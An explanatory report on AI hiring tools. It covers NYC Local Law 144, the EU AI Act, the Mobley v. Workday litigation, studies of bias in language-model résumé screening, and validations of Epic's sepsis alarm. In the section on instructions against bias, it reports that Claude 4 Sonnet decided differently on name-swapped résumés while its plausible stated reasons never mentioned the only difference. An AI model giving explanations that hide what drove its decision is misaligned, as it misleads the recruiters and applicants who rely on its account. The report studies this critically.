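Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the agency's commissioner in January 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the agency's actions in his first months. The agency sued a food delivery company over couriers' pay, announced a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms, and won a judgment against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal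 fees. None of the actions on the list, which dates from April, was brought under Local Law 144.

Hiring tools could be next. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in telling clients to prepare for investigations, so the article is weak evidence of what the agency will do. It is not clear that DCWP fined anyone under Local Law 144 in 2026.

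A bill introduced in the New York City Council in May would create an office inside DCWP to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, though the office could not impose penalties itself. The Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Neither measure would set a minimum impact ratio.

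### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes most systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk but, unlike Local Law 144, does not generally require an outside audit of them. The provider, usually the vendor, checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. The notified bodies that assess some other high-risk systems have no role in this process.

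These requirements go well beyond the calculations New York requires. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Regulators can demand the documentation, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a provider does not have to publish impact ratios, so a job applicant in Paris could have much stronger legal protection than one in New York without having any published figures to look at.

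The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. An employer should confirm which date applies to its vendor before assuming that the law already requires a declaration of conformity.

Self-assessment has the same strengths and weaknesses as other internal testing. The European and New York approaches could work together. The vendor would be responsible for building the tool carefully, and an outside auditor would check what happens to each employer's applicants.

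### What the law has achieved

Local Law 144 has made public numbers that vendors and employers had little reason to release. When Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues studied hiring vendors in 2020, they had to rely largely on marketing claims. The disclosures let Gerchick and colleagues build a dataset of selection rates and impact ratios that anyone can now use to compare tools and auditors. Even a flawed audit lets an employer question its sample, its date and the number of people with no recorded race.

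Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the law has also created paid work for auditors and a place to try out methods. Some of the firms that do these audits have since proposed improvements to the rules. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations and call for a central collection of audits, a standard format and the preservation of old reports. These changes would cost little compared with a programme of inspections. A central collection would also let the city identify expired audits without waiting for a complaint.

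Some evidence suggests that the law changed behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using automated tools. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. Employers do not have to publish selection rates for human recruiters, so an applicant cannot tell whether the alternative is fairer. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not determine whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it, or just making it harder to monitor.

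## Who is liable when a vendor's tool screens applicants: Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, but older laws against job discrimination do. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued under those laws against Workday, whose software many large employers use to collect and sort job applications. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in screening its customers' applicants. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, has so far ruled mainly on which claims can go forward and who can join the suit.

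### What the applicants allege

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's account. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, all without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

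Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learn from biased data and reflect employers' existing preferences. His résumé does not state his race or age, but it lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He also alleges that the tools use personality tests, on which people with depression may do worse, and "pymetrics", which apparently refers to the game-based assessments. Workday's lawyers later told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI products, but they offered no evidence for this at the time.

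A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias on its own. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. For someone with a 3% chance each time, it would be about 1 in 20:

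0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Judge Lin thought the rejections, their timing and the allegations about biased training data made the claim plausible. A plausible claim was all Mobley needed at this stage, when a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true.

### An agent that the law treats as an employer

Mobley sued under four federal laws, including Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Those three apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said a software vendor was neither.

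Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. She ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. If he proves this, Workday will count as an employer under these laws. Lin did not need to decide his other theory, that Workday was an "indirect employer".

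Many vendors would fall outside this ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer alone chose the rule. Lin distinguished such software from tools that determine which applicants should advance.

She also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

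Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, including one under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to disadvantage anyone. The case continued as a disparate-impact claim, so the plaintiffs must prove that Workday's tools caused a significant disparity.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday automatically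 rejected the applicant.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out the cutoff.

This certification was preliminary and only let the plaintiffs notify possible members. People must opt in to a collective action like this one, whereas a typical class action for damages includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Workday had warned that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, but that figure does not show how many of them its AI had scored. Just over 15,000 people eventually joined.

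Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so Workday has a serious argument on appeal.

### The California claims

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed these at first, then let them proceed in June 2026 after the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a vendor acting as an employer's agent is directly liable under this law for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove a case against each customer first. They also do not have to live in California, which could make the state's law important to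 any California-based vendor of hiring tools.

In the same ruling, Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out people with health conditions based on indirect signs such as employment gaps. She removed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so she did not decide whether either had merit.

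### The position in December 2026

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, which Lin will consider at a hearing on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on both, applicants would have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford.

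Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. If that is accurate, it is a serious gap in an age discrimination case.

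Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from almost 500 that had not. But similar overall rejection rates can hide a difference between groups. For example, an employer without the tool might advance 5% of both older and younger applicants, while an employer with it advances 3% of older applicants and 7% of younger ones. If each age group supplies half the applicants, both employers reject 95% of them, but the impact ratio for older applicants at the employer with the tool is 0.43.

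### Why the employer stays exposed

Mobley sued Workday but none of its customers. The agency theory adds the vendor as a possible defendant but does not release the employer, and Lin noted that employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), an employment lawyer advises employers to screen vendors "even if they advertise that they're bias-free". Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

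A vendor's bias report does little to change this, because disparate-impact liability does not depend on what the employer intended or believed. Suppose a report gives an impact ratio of 0.95 for Black applicants across all the vendor's customers, but one employer interviews only people rated "strong" and its own ratio is 0.70. A rejected applicant can sue over that lower ratio, and the employer's trust in the report is not a defense.

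The employer would instead need to show that the rating is job-related, with evidence that people rated "strong" do better in that job than people rated "good". A bias report does not normally contain this evidence.

### What a contract can shift

A contract can set who pays for a discrimination claim, but it cannot take away an applicant's right to sue the employer. A warranty is a promise about the product that lets the buyer claim compensation if it proves false. A warranty that the tool is "designed to reduce bias" promises very little. An employer can check a warranty that the tool's impact ratio was at least 0.9 in a named test, though that warranty does not cover the employer's own applicants.

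In an indemnity, the vendor agrees to cover the employer's costs if someone sues. The indemnity's value depends on its limits. If the vendor caps its liability at one year's fees of $200,000 and a case costs $3 million, the employer pays the other $2.8 million. A vendor may also exclude losses caused by the employer's settings, and would then blame the cut-off score the employer chose.

Courts might not fully enforce a vendor's promise to indemnify an employer for discrimination. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII had no right to make the unions pay a share. That case did not concern an indemnity, but in *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010) a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer pass all its liability for inaccessible housing to its architect, despite their contract.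 Courts could treat hiring software differently, but an employer should ask a lawyer whether its indemnity is enforceable. The vendor's AI insurance policy may not cover discrimination, so the employer should not rely on that either.

Audit rights are more useful for preventing a claim. An employer can negotiate for test results by group, notice of model changes, and help with its own checks. The employer may already have the most important data. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that Workday's contract gives customers ownership of their applicants' records and generally bars Workday from looking at applicants' confidential personal data.

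That clause has also affected the lawsuit. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Some employers that received subpoenas had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. An employer can therefore be subpoenaed in a case against its vendor without being a defendant.

### What Workday has said about its testing

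After the June ruling, a spokesperson told HR Dive that Workday's technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The company also said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

Even if the first statement is true, it does not answer a disparate-impact claim, because a tool can ignore age and still mark down people who earned their last qualification long ago, who may tend to be older. The second statement is relevant, but Workday gave no figures with it.

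Workday also announced in 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers how the company manages AI, not how often Candidate Skills Match rates older and younger applicants "strong."

To answer the plaintiffs, Workday would need test results for each feature at issue, covering the versions in use since September 2020. The tests would have to compare applicants by race, sex and age, use real applications or close matches, and report results for particular jobs and settings as well as overall. Disability is harder to test for because few applicants disclose it, but a tester could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in a gap for medical leave. If the tests showed a difference between groups, Workday would also need evidence that the ratings predict job performance.

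It is unclear how much of this evidence exists. Mobley's lawyers asked for the group membership of people in the data that Workday had used to evaluate bias. In a 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's answer that "no such data exists". Workday may still have tested for bias, since a tester can infer race or sex from names or use made-up résumés. But a buyer would want to know which method Workday used and how accurate it was.

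### Why the plaintiffs cannot see the tests

The plaintiffs tried to get Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, including the data, code and results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied their request in May 2026, ruling that all of this material was covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

Privilege does not normally protect facts, and the plaintiffs argued that a company cannot hide technical work by putting a lawyer in charge of it. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, gives Beeler's reasons for disagreeing. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data themselves, for legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The lawyers' choices about what to test could also reveal how they saw the company's legal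 risks.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by sharing 2023 test data for Spotlight, another of the features at issue, with an outside auditor. Beeler rejected this argument because Workday had told the public that the tests existed but had not relied on them in court to argue that its tools were unbiased. Lin upheld her decision in June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

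Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that a company risks losing the privilege over its test results once it uses favourable ones as a defence. If Workday's tests went well, it may have to show the plaintiffs the details to benefit from them. It could instead hire an expert to run new tests for the trial, but the plaintiffs could then question the expert's data and methods.

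The ruling weakens Workday's public assurance to customers. Workday tells the public that it tests its products to confirm they do no harm, but it told the court that the tests at issue were for legal advice. Both statements can be true if Workday runs separate sets of tests, but a customer that has seen neither set must rely on Workday's account of the results.

### When a bad result becomes evidence

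An audit that finds a disparity can help a plaintiff prove it and identify the tool that produced it. If the auditor also found an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity and the company refused to adopt it, the plaintiff has evidence that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

The audit can also prove that the company knew about the tool's discriminatory effect. That knowledge alone is not enough to establish a claim of intentional discrimination, and Lin relied on an appeals court decision saying so when she dismissed those claims. But it can increase what an employer owes, because the ADEA lets a court double an award of back pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded that risk.

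Beeler has already ordered Workday to hand over some evidence of this kind, namely its federal filings on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so she thought the filings were relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities.

How a company responds to a bad audit result therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an audit in March finds an impact ratio of 0.65. If the employer stops using the tool, finds the cause and retests in May, it can show that it took the problem seriously. If it does nothing and screens another 10,000 people, the audit and its failure to act will be some of the best evidence future plaintiffs have.

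### Private tests and public audits

These rules give companies a reason to run two kinds of test. Houston Harbaugh advises them to keep tests done to get legal advice separate from tests done to comply with regulations. The lawyers can then look confidentially for the worst problems, while an outside auditor produces a report for customers or publication.

There is a good argument for confidential testing. A company that fears every bad result will end up in court may test less, or avoid testing the groups and jobs where it expects trouble. Confidentiality lets it test thoroughly, and fixing the faults it finds helps applicants even if they never hear about them.

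But the arrangement also lets a company show buyers only its favorable results. Its lawyers might test 20 jobs and find serious gaps in four, then have an outside auditor calculate one pooled ratio that looks fine. A buyer should ask whether the vendor has done other tests of the same product and whether any found a larger gap. The vendor may refuse to answer but could still let the buyer's own auditor test the product, since privilege over the old tests does not prevent new ones.

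Whether bias test results stay private depends partly on why the tests were done, even when an outside auditor runs them. If a law firm commissions outside experts to help it give legal advice, privilege may cover their work. Plaintiffs can much more easily obtain a company's own routine tests, which engineers run to improve the product. A bias audit under Local Law 144 is meant to be published, so an employer can hardly claim that its published figures are confidential.

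### California and Colorado give testing legal weight

California's regulations on automated hiring tools took effect on 1 October 2025. They make testing for bias relevant to discrimination claims and defences, though they do not require a bias audit. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about the results. It can also count a lack of testing against the employer. Employers must keep data from these tools for four years.

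An employer that wants credit for its testing in California will have to disclose enough for a court to judge it, however thorough the testing was. Houston Harbaugh adds that rules encouraging routine audits make it easier for plaintiffs to argue that a test had an ordinary business purpose and so was never privileged.

Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that carries out the required impact assessments and other steps is presumed to have taken reasonable care. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, can try to rebut that presumption.

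In March 2026, HR Dive expected the Colorado law to take effect at the end of June. The state had already postponed it once, from February, and politicians were still discussing a replacement that spring. An employer should check which version applies, and from what date, before doing an assessment to try to earn that presumption.

### Federal agencies step back, but private suits continue

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* also reports that the EEOC deleted its guidance on assessing hiring software for adverse impact. Lin certified the age collective about three weeks after the order.

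A president can tell agencies which cases to bring but cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised them under the ADEA in 2005. Applicants must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing under either law, but they can sue even if the agency does nothing. State agencies and courts can still apply state law.

The order may have changed less for AI hiring than it seems. Even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It had, however, filed a brief supporting Mobley.

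The EEOC's views can still affect private cases. When Lin ruled that the ADEA protects job applicants from disparate impact, she found the agency's longstanding interpretation persuasive, although she was not bound by it. If the EEOC reverses that interpretation, future plaintiffs will lose a useful argument. They will also have no federal investigator to demand an employer's records, so they will have to pay their own lawyers and statisticians to get the data.

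## When test conditions differ from real use: language models in hiring and a sepsis alarm

If a California court weighs an employer's bias testing, it should ask how closely the test resembled the employer's use of the tool. pymetrics' models passed bias tests on past players, but some then failed on real applicants, and neither study could establish why. Researchers got clearer answers for two other kinds of system by changing the test conditions and measuring how much the results changed. One kind uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen job candidates. The other is an alarm that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

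### Instructions against bias that stopped working

An employer can give a language model a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate. To reduce bias, the employer can also tell the model to ignore race and sex, and earlier studies had found that this worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked when the request looked more like a real employer's. Karvonen was an independent researcher, and Marks worked at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models that anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

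In the simple test, each model judged real résumés from IT workers. The researchers changed only the name and pronouns, to signal a different race or sex. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. One forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about 2 percentage points or less.

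The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's text, which had seemed a likely cause.

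Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates in the realistic test. An 11-point gap around that average means roughly 45% of Black candidates and 34% of White candidates, so the impact ratio for White candidates is:

34 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.76

Mistral had accepted 87% in the simple test, and a 2-point gap around that figure gives a ratio of about 0.98. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would therefore have passed the model in the simple test and flagged it in the other.

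The acceptance rate may explain part of the change. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. But the larger Gemma-3 model accepted 83% of candidates in the realistic test and still showed a gap, so the acceptance rate can't be the whole explanation.

The gaps were also hard to predict. When the researchers asked the commercial models to give reasons before answering, the gap that Meta's details had produced disappeared. It returned when they added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The written reasons never mentioned race or sex. Claude 4 Sonnet gave different answers to the two versions of 63 résumés, and none of its explanations mentioned the only difference between them. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same record of military IT work, and gave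 plausible reasons both times. A recruiter checking the explanations one by one would have found nothing wrong.

### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy inside the four downloadable models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran invented descriptions of people through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. This gave them one direction that tracked race and another that tracked sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to a neutral point on both. For a single direction the edit is:

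v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about men average 6 on the sex direction and texts about women average 2, the edit moves every text to 4.

The edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group, such as Morehouse's. The models' scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

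In the realistic test, the remedy also raised the smaller Gemma-3 model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that explanation seems incomplete. Closing a 12-point gap between two equal-sized groups by raising the lower acceptance rate would raise the average by only 6 points, not 13.5. An employer with 1,000 applicants would have had about 135 more people to interview, so anyone using this remedy should recheck the cut-off as well as the gap.

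An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet has no access to the model's activations, so it can't make the edit itself and would have to ask the developer to make it.

### Newer models and other hiring tasks

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

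The gaps are in the same direction as in Karvonen and Marks, but the racial gaps are much smaller. One likely reason is that the request was simpler. It gave the company, job title, location and date, but included no careers-page text, no demand for the top 10% and no instruction against bias. GPT-5.4-mini therefore did well under conditions closer to the simple test, and we don't know whether it would do as well with an actual employer's instructions.

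Even the direction of the bias varies between studies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models by having them estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Much of that gap came from wording the researchers had added on purpose, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An auditor who checked only interview decisions could miss a gap in pay.

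Asking a model for reasons isn't a dependable safeguard either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that doing so tended to increase bias across 18 models. It also found that results were less fair when a model scored candidates separately and the top scorers made the shortlist than when it compared candidates directly. Small shifts in score can decide who makes a shortlist, even when two groups' average scores are close.

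### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. For example, two patients with sepsis might score 9 and 4, and three without it might score 5, 2 and 1. The sepsis patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of about 0.5.

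*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

The hospital's alarm went off at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

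TechTarget reports that a review by researchers at Northwell Health found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model in outside evaluations, so Michigan's result was not an outlier.

### How one model can score 0.87 and 0.47

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A critic quoted by MedCity News (2021) said this trained the model to find "which patients will be billed for sepsis".

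The timing matters because the model also used antibiotics as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score can rise, and the model appears to have predicted something the doctor already knew. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan by changing which of the model's scores they counted:

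| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning, and there the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop in performance is expected because a score from early in a stay is based on fewer test results. The vendor could still have truthfully reported the result in the first row.

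### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic responded that the Michigan analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the alarm threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that customers could see the full formula (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

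The point about the threshold is fair, since a higher one would have given nurses fewer false alarms. But the model would then have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUC would have been the same, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. The open formula is a better point, because hospitals could have used it to check the model themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them.

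Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

This time, testing supported the vendor's figures. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the newer version of its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

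False alarms remained a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, so a buyer reading the 2026 results should first check which version it has.

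### Who is best placed to notice each difference

The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic, but their own hospital used the alarm, so their study was, strictly speaking, a deployer's check and not an outside audit. Most employers and small hospitals have no such research staff and need to know which checks they can do themselves and which require outside help.

When the patient population changes, the deployer usually notices first. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after COVID-19 arrived. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. The share of patients setting off the original Epic alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alarms rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At Michigan, nurses complained and the hospital paused the alarm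 within about a month of its first COVID-19 admission. An annual audit would not have caught the change that fast. The study didn't measure whether the extra alarms were correct.

A vendor can see how results vary between customers, which a single hospital can't. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A vendor that knows this can warn a cancer centre before it buys. Accuracy doesn't always fall in a new place, though. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Duke Health's own sepsis model scored between 0.906 and 0.960 in another health system's emergency departments.

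*Different inputs.* Only the deployer knows exactly what goes into the system each day. A hiring vendor can't test a careers-page paragraph that its customer will paste in next year. Inputs also differ between hospitals, in less obvious ways. Epic's new model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. If an employer lacks the skill to design a paired test like Karvonen and Marks's, an outside auditor is the best person to run it, provided that the employer hands over its real instructions and the auditor uses them unedited.

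A model's measured accuracy depends partly on how the outcome is defined. The vendor knows which definition it used but has little reason to question one that gives good results, and an outside subject expert is more likely to question it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores from Epic's new model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hiring tool can have the same problem. If a vendor trains it to predict whom recruiters advanced in the past, high accuracy shows that it imitates recruiters, but an employer may want to know who does the job well.

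*Later changes to the model.* The vendor is the first to know about these changes, and may be the only one. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and was no longer significant in GPT-5.4-mini. A hiring vendor that switched between these models would make its last bias audit obsolete, even if nothing on the customer's screen changed. An employer whose contract entitles it to notice of such changes can keep a fixed set of résumés with swapped names and rerun them each time. It should also rerun them after changing its own instructions to the model, since that alone created a gap in the 2025 experiment.

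### When the outside test is the unrealistic one

An outsider who tests with invented candidates or old records can also misjudge a system that its owner watches every day. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally supply. In practice, a recruiter might also overrule the model. Their 12-point gap is good evidence that a test result may not hold under new conditions, but it isn't an estimate of the gap at any particular company.

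A trial of the original sepsis alarm is a stronger example. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which staff also saw the alarm. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that patients in the second group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. This is a vendor's summary, but the trial was independent. MetroHealth had doctors and pharmacists respond to the alarms as a team, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the model. Still, a hospital deciding whether to switch the alarm on should care more about a result like this than about an AUC.

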